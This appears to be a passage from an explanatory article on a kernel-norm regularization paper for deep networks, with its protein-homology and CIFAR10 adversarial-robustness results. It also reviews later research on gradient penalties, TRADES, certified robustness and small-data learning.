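Remote homology detection means recognizing that a protein belongs to a superfamily, a group with a common ancestor, even when its sequence is quite different from those of known members. The authors prepared 102 yes-or-no tasks from a public database, each with 100 training sequences. For each task, they withheld one whole family within the superfamily to supply the positive test cases, so the network had to recognize members of a family it had not seen in training. The network has three convolutional layers and takes each protein as input in the form of a string over an alphabet of 20 amino acids.

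Since 100 sequences are too few to tune each task separately, the authors chose one group of settings for each method on the first 51 tasks and reported the average score on the other 51. The score, auROC50, is the area under the curve of true detections against false alarms, up to a false-alarm rate of 50%, so higher is better. The slash separates scores without augmentation from scores with it. Augmentation here means replacing each amino acid, with probability 0.1, by a different one chosen at random.

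| Method | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay / constraint alone | 0.432 / 0.544 | 0.583 / 0.615 |
| PGD training | 0.488 / 0.554 | 0.615 / 0.622 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.551 / 0.570 | 0.581 / 0.634 |
| Function-gradient penalty | 0.566 / 0.598 | 0.576 / 0.617 |
| Perturbation penalty | 0.577 / 0.611 | 0.631 / 0.639 |

These are the largest gains in the paper and the best evidence for combining bounds. Using the perturbation penalty with the constraint raises the score from 0.432 to 0.631 without augmentation. Adding the constraint improves the results of all four penalties, and in six of eight cases the combination also beats the constraint alone.

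The perturbation penalty outperforms the function-gradient penalty, plausibly because its search may move towards other valid protein sequences. Each position in a protein is a column with a single 1 and nineteen 0s, so the possible inputs are isolated points. Unlike the gradient, the perturbation search goes beyond those points.

These figures have two weaknesses. Some test sequences may also occur in the tasks used for tuning, possibly with a different label, as the authors acknowledge. They used the tuning tasks only to choose a few settings for each method, so the leak is probably small, but the test is not fully independent. The scores also changed considerably between Mairal's slides and the published table. In the slides, weight decay scored 0.501 without augmentation and the best combination 0.630, a gap of 0.129. In the published table the gap is 0.199, almost entirely because the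 score for weight decay fell. The best method is the same in both versions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Robustness to attacks

For the robustness experiments, Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11 on the full CIFAR10 training set, with augmentation, for 300 epochs. They attacked the test images with 40 projected gradient steps, limiting the Euclidean length of each perturbation. The main plots use limits of 0.1 and 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 0.02.

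Stronger regularization usually makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images, so a single number for each method would be misleading. The authors trained networks with each method at several regularization strengths and plotted each network's accuracy under attack against its clean accuracy. The points for one method form a trade-off curve. One method is better than another where its curve is higher, because it is then more robust at the same clean accuracy. In Mairal's slides, the axis for accuracy under attack runs from about 76% to 86% for perturbations of length 0.1, and from about 10% to 50% for length 1.0. The clean accuracy axis in the second plot runs from about 50% to 90%.

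The best method depends on the size of the attack:

- Against small perturbations, the loss-gradient penalty at low strength is a good choice. It improves robustness while keeping clean accuracy high.
- At higher strengths PGD training is better, because the gradient no longer predicts well what happens at the edge of a larger ball. PGD training also does best among networks that remain accurate on clean images.
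- The perturbation penalty can be useful against large perturbations, where a network must give up more clean accuracy to be robust.

The new penalties therefore don't replace PGD training as a defence, but they do offer some protection against attacks they weren't designed for. When the adversary could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, PGD training with the matching limit helped, and the perturbation and function-gradient penalties also gave some robustness, even against large attacks.

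Spectral norm constraints alone did not produce robust networks, although they worked well on small datasets. They limit only an upper bound, and a network can be steep around its training images without exceeding it. The cap on each layer's norm is also hard to set, because small changes in it multiply across layers. Over eleven layers, a cap of 1.4 allows the product of the spectral norms of the rearranged filters (not the full convolutions) to reach about 40, while a cap of 0.8 keeps it below 0.1.

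Adding PGD training addresses the local steepness directly, and the combination was more robust to strong attacks than PGD training alone. Tighter caps lowered clean accuracy but could improve robustness at length 1.0. Bietti's code page for the paper, *Regularization of deep networks using the RKHS norm*, gives an example that combines PGD training at a radius of 2.0 with a cap of 0.8. This network classified about 47% of test images correctly under a 100-step attack of length 1.0, a stronger attack than the one in the paper. The best figure Bietti had found elsewhere was 39.9%, but he cautioned that it came from a different architecture and a different, possibly stronger, attack.

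### What happened to the norm

The authors also compared the lower and upper bounds in the trained networks. Stronger regularization limited both bounds for the perturbation and function-gradient penalties. With PGD training, the lower bound ‖f‖_δ fell as the radius grew, but the product of the layers' spectral norms rose.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose two training points lie at 0 and 1, and the network must output −1 at the first and +1 at the second. A straight line does this with a slope of 2, and a perturbation of length 0.4 changes the output by 0.8. PGD training with a radius of 0.4 favours a function that stays at −1 up to 0.4 and at +1 from 0.6 onwards. Perturbing the training points by 0.4 then does not change the output, so a lower bound measured there is zero. But the function must rise from −1 to +1 between 0.4 and 0.6, with a slope of 10, five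 times that of the straight line.

Bietti and colleagues similarly suggest that separating whole balls around the training images may require a more complex function than separating the images themselves, so strong PGD training may produce a network with a large RKHS norm that is stable only near its training data. On CIFAR10, this local stability was still enough to protect many test images.

The measurements show that the two bounds can move in opposite directions in trained networks, but they don't prove that the norm increased. The true norm lies above the lower bound, and the product of spectral norms is only a rough proxy for the upper bound, so the norm could have moved in either direction.

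The same uncertainty limits the paper's plots of normalized margins. The authors divided each margin by ‖f‖_δ, a lower bound computed on 1,000 training examples, because the norm ‖f‖_H in Proposition 1 is unknown. The normalized margins can therefore be too large. For perturbations of length 0.1, the proposition requires a normalized margin above 0.2. If an example has margin 1 and the lower bound is 2, its normalized margin is 0.5, which meets the requirement. But if the true norm is 20, the correct value is 0.05, and the example fails. The plots can suggest how regularization strength affects margins, but they don't certify that any network is robust.

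## Reception and later evidence from other researchers

*Framing RNN as a kernel method* (2021) applies the paper's idea of regularizing networks with a kernel's norm beyond image models, to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. It rewrites such a network as a linear function of the sequence's signature, a list of features computed from repeated integrals along the sequence. It cites Bietti and colleagues for the use of an RKHS norm as a regularizer, and proposes adding the squared norm of the recurrent network to the training loss. Cutting off a series expansion after N terms makes this norm computable, at least approximately, so the method doesn't use Bietti and colleagues' penalties, which are based on separate lower and upper bounds. The norm is still difficult to compute, and finding substitutes that need less computation is left to future work.

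AMiner, an index of academic papers, lists 75 citations of the paper. Citation counts vary widely between indexes, and they include papers that only mention the methods in passing as well as papers that use them.

### Other theories of the same methods

Several groups connected gradient penalties, adversarial training and spectral norms at about the same time. Their results resemble the paper's, but that alone doesn't show influence. Finlay, Calder and colleagues published *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* in August 2018, a month before the first version of the kernel paper. They showed that adversarial training is equivalent to total variation regularization, which penalizes the average steepness of a function, and combined it with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the maximum steepness. Their generalization guarantee doesn't depend on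 the number of layers, but the amount of data it requires grows very quickly with the dimension of the input. The kernel paper's margin bound avoids this problem for functions of small norm, but it depends on a norm that nobody can compute.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved a more exact equivalence in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. Their version of adversarial training penalizes the distance between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, so it is closer to the perturbation penalty than to ordinary PGD training. Near an image, a ReLU network is linear, so a small perturbation δ changes the outputs by Jδ, where J is the matrix of output gradients at that image. The largest change for a perturbation of length ε is ε times the spectral norm of J. The gradient of ½‖Jδ‖² is JᵀJδ, so repeatedly following it and rescaling δ amounts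 to the power method for finding that norm.

This spectral norm measures the steepness of the whole network at one image, and it can be much smaller than the product of the layers' norms. In the earlier example of a layer that doubles one input followed by a layer that discards it, J has norm 0.5 while the product is 2. Roth and colleagues therefore explain why a perturbation search controls local steepness, but their result does not limit how the network behaves far from the data.

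For classifiers with many classes, it also matters which gradients a penalty includes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, analysed how several such penalties are related in ReLU networks. Two of them are easy to compare. Let g₁, …, g_K be the gradients of the K class outputs. Jacobian regularization penalizes Σ‖gⱼ‖², while the cross-Lipschitz functional penalizes the differences between gradients:

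Σ ‖gⱼ − gₖ‖² = 2K Σ‖gⱼ‖² − 2‖Σgⱼ‖²,

where the sum on the left runs over all pairs of classes. The last term removes changes that are common to all outputs. Such changes don't affect the prediction, because raising every class score by 1 leaves the same class on top. The kernel paper adds up a separate penalty for each output, so it also penalizes these harmless changes.

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) derives a penalty similar to the perturbation penalty by looking for pairs of inputs that violate a Lipschitz limit. Random pairs work poorly because, like random noise in the linear model, they mostly miss the steepest direction, so the method searches for an adversarial partner for each input. Unlike the perturbation penalty, it penalizes only the amount by which the slope exceeds a chosen limit K, so it doesn't push an already smooth function towards being constant.

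Researchers disagree more about generative adversarial networks. Bietti and colleagues interpret both gradient penalties and spectral normalization as ways to limit the discriminator's RKHS norm. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) interprets gradient penalties the same way, using a Gaussian kernel, but concludes that the two techniques are not interchangeable. Spectral normalization limits how steep the discriminator is, while a gradient penalty helps ensure that the discriminator's gradient changes gradually as the generator changes, which stabilizes training. This supports using both because their effects differ, not because together they estimate one norm more accurately.

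*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective on Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper, proposes using a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how similarly their outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Very wide, fully trained networks behave like regression with this kernel, so its RKHS norm is a natural choice for regularizing them.

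A kernel that is quick to compute also allows better lower bounds on a function's norm. If a function takes the values v = (v₁, …, vₘ) at m inputs, and the matrix G holds the kernel values for all pairs of those inputs, the squared norm is at least vᵀG⁻¹v. Suppose two inputs each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and the function is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. The formula gives a norm of at least 1.15, while the difference between the two outputs gives a bound of only 1. The kernel paper's penalties use one pair of images at a time, so they miss this extra information, but they avoid computing the convolutional kernel, which is slow.

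### Stronger attacks

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two gradient-based attacks that adjust their step sizes automatically, one that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and one that uses no gradients. They applied it to more than 50 published models, and in all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

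A gradient attack can fail because a network's outputs are large. In the earlier example with margin 3, the slope of the logistic loss was about 0.047. Multiplying all outputs by 10 raises the margin to 30 and reduces the slope to about 10⁻¹³. The boundary between the classes hasn't moved, so the network is no more robust, but rounding errors may now cause an attack that follows the gradient of the loss to fail.

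This kind of rescaling lowers the loss-gradient penalty on correctly classified examples but raises the perturbation and function-gradient penalties, because those act directly on the outputs. The 40-step attack in the kernel paper could therefore have overstated the robustness of some methods more than others. This makes the small differences between the paper's trade-off curves less trustworthy than the large gap between regularized and unregularized networks.

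### Separating the penalty from the loss

The perturbation penalty leaves the ordinary loss on clean images alone and adds a separate term for stability. The best-known method with this structure is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. For each image it minimizes

L(y, f(x)) + β max D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

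where D measures how far the predicted class probabilities move and β sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. As in the perturbation penalty, the second term needs no label.

Unlike the perturbation penalty, TRADES averages its second term over all images instead of taking the worst one in the mini-batch, and it compares probabilities instead of raw outputs. With two classes and a logistic output, a fall in the raw output from 5 to 4 only lowers the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%. A fall from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the prediction, and D is about 26 times as large. The perturbation penalty is the same for both falls. TRADES therefore has most effect on uncertain images, where stability matters most for the prediction, while the perturbation penalty aims to control the function everywhere.

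Under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to about 8/255, TRADES classifies about 53% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 44% for the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of this gap comes from training the PGD network for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, and that stopping PGD training near the peak was enough to match TRADES. A separate penalty is therefore competitive with PGD training, but not clearly better. Overfitting may also have affected the kernel paper's comparison, because its networks trained for 300 epochs and PGD training may have passed its peak.

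Bietti and colleagues suggested that a penalty that doesn't require labels could use unlabelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) confirmed the value of such images with a different method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR10, used it to label 500,000 additional images, and then trained a robust network on all the images with a TRADES-style objective. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to nearly 60%. Later work replaced the collected images with synthetic ones from generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% this way in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using much larger networks and far more computation. These gains came from more data and larger models trained on adversarial examples, not from closer control of an RKHS norm.

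Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images, and the kernel view helps to explain why. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR10 with three limits on how much each pixel could change. As the limit rose, accuracy under attack increased, clean accuracy fell, and the margins on test images clustered more closely around zero. The gap between training and test performance also narrowed, so adversarial training acted as a regularizer. However, a narrow gap does not imply good accuracy, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap.

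Wen and colleagues attribute the small margins to the layers' singular values, which became more alike under stronger adversarial training. Each layer then stretches different directions by more similar amounts, and the network smooths out differences between classes along with adversarial noise. This is compatible with the kernel paper's finding that the product of the layers' spectral norms rose with the PGD radius, because singular values can become more alike while the largest one grows. For example, a layer with singular values 3 and 3 has no spread but a larger spectral norm than a layer with values 0.5 and 2. Wen and colleagues recommend gentler ways to build in robustness. A separate penalty is a natural candidate, but they did not test the kernel paper's penalties.

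### Gradient penalties on large images

Bietti et al. tested their gradient penalties only on small inputs. Applying such penalties to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder, partly because penalizing a gradient normally requires backpropagating twice. In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) avoided the second pass by estimating the gradient's length from the change in loss over one small step. They trained robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and found the results competitive with adversarial training.

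Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) later reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a gradient penalty, compared with 56% for a leading form of adversarial training. The penalty required about 60% as much computation as adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, they found that success depended on smooth activation functions and that the penalty worked much less well with ReLU. A plausible reason is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope at an image gives no information about its slope beyond the next kink.

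This is relevant to the kernel paper because its theory assumes smooth activations, while its experiments use ReLU. The use of ReLU may partly explain why PGD training outperformed gradient penalties at larger perturbation radii. Many newer architectures use smooth activations, which brings them closer to the theory in this respect.

### Spectral norms and certificates

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, independently combined adversarial training with limits on spectral norms. Like Bietti and colleagues, they started from a margin bound on robust error, and they found that the limits improved robustness on new images. They computed the norm of the full convolution, whereas Bietti and colleagues had limited only the norm of the rearranged filter weights. Their results support Bietti and colleagues' finding that combining the two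 methods resists strong attacks better than PGD training alone.

A spectral norm limit can also provide what no attack can, a guarantee for an individual image. Suppose the network's vector of class outputs has Lipschitz constant at most L. A perturbation of length ε then moves this vector by at most Lε, and the difference between two of its entries by at most √2·Lε. If the correct class leads the runner-up by m, no perturbation shorter than

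m / (√2·L)

can change the prediction. With a lead of 1.4 and L = 5, the certified radius is about 0.2.

The networks in the kernel paper can't provide useful certificates of this kind. For a 3×3 filter, the full convolution can stretch an image up to three times as much as the rearranged weights indicate. Over the eight convolutional layers of VGG-11, this could multiply L by 3⁸ = 6,561 and shrink every certified radius in proportion.

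ReLU causes a further loss. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But each of the two layers then has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that ReLU networks whose layers all have norm at most 1 can't represent |x|. They replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs, which preserves the norm of the input vector. A tight cap on a ReLU network removes useful functions along with unstable ones, which is one possible explanation for the weak robustness that Bietti and colleagues found with spectral norm constraints alone.

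Later researchers built the limit into the network's architecture and trained for a large certified radius. A common test on CIFAR10 requires a guarantee against perturbations of Euclidean length 36/255, or about 0.14. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, correctly classified and certified 58% of test images. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) raised this to about 78% in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, using larger layers and generated training images. The kernel paper's networks correctly classified between about 76% and 86% of images under actual attacks of length 0.1, but without any guarantee. Certified methods have therefore made the paper's upper-bound approach much more useful, but only by redesigning the network, which the paper's methods were meant to avoid.

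### Small datasets

The most direct independent test of the small-data claim is unfavourable. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods for small image datasets. They included the loss-gradient penalty because it had done well in Bietti and colleagues' experiments. They tuned every method separately on six datasets, including photographs, medical images and satellite data. Ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate, weight decay and batch size beat seven of the eight, including the gradient penalty.

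The benchmark did not include the paper's new penalties or its combinations with spectral norm constraints, so it doesn't refute the paper's results. But it suggests that gains of a few points over weight decay can disappear when the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method. It is less relevant to the digit and protein experiments, where the gains were larger and the inputs quite different.

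Pretraining has changed the problem of learning from few labels more than any regularizer has. In *Big Transfer*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained a network on about 300 million images, then adapted it to CIFAR10 with ten labelled examples per class (100 in total). It reached 97% accuracy, whereas the best network in the kernel paper reached 55% with 1,000 labels.

Mialon, the paper's second author, discussed this shift in his doctoral thesis. Mialon (2022), in *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings*, calls pretrained models a promising but limited answer to the shortage of labels. They need huge datasets in the first place, and fields such as rare diseases may have no suitable model. He credits the 2019 paper with improving generalization and robustness on small image datasets, with the same caveat about ReLU networks that the paper itself makes.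 (The robustness experiments in fact used all of CIFAR10.)

Mialon's later methods use kernels differently. They replace some of a network's learnable parts with known functions that reflect the structure of the data, instead of penalizing the norm of a standard network. One such layer uses a kernel to compare each input with a set of reference points and passes the similarities on as features. It can learn these reference points without labels, and the choice of kernel builds prior knowledge into the model before training. Mialon applied this approach to proteins and other sequences, and used kernels to encode the structure of molecules in transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.
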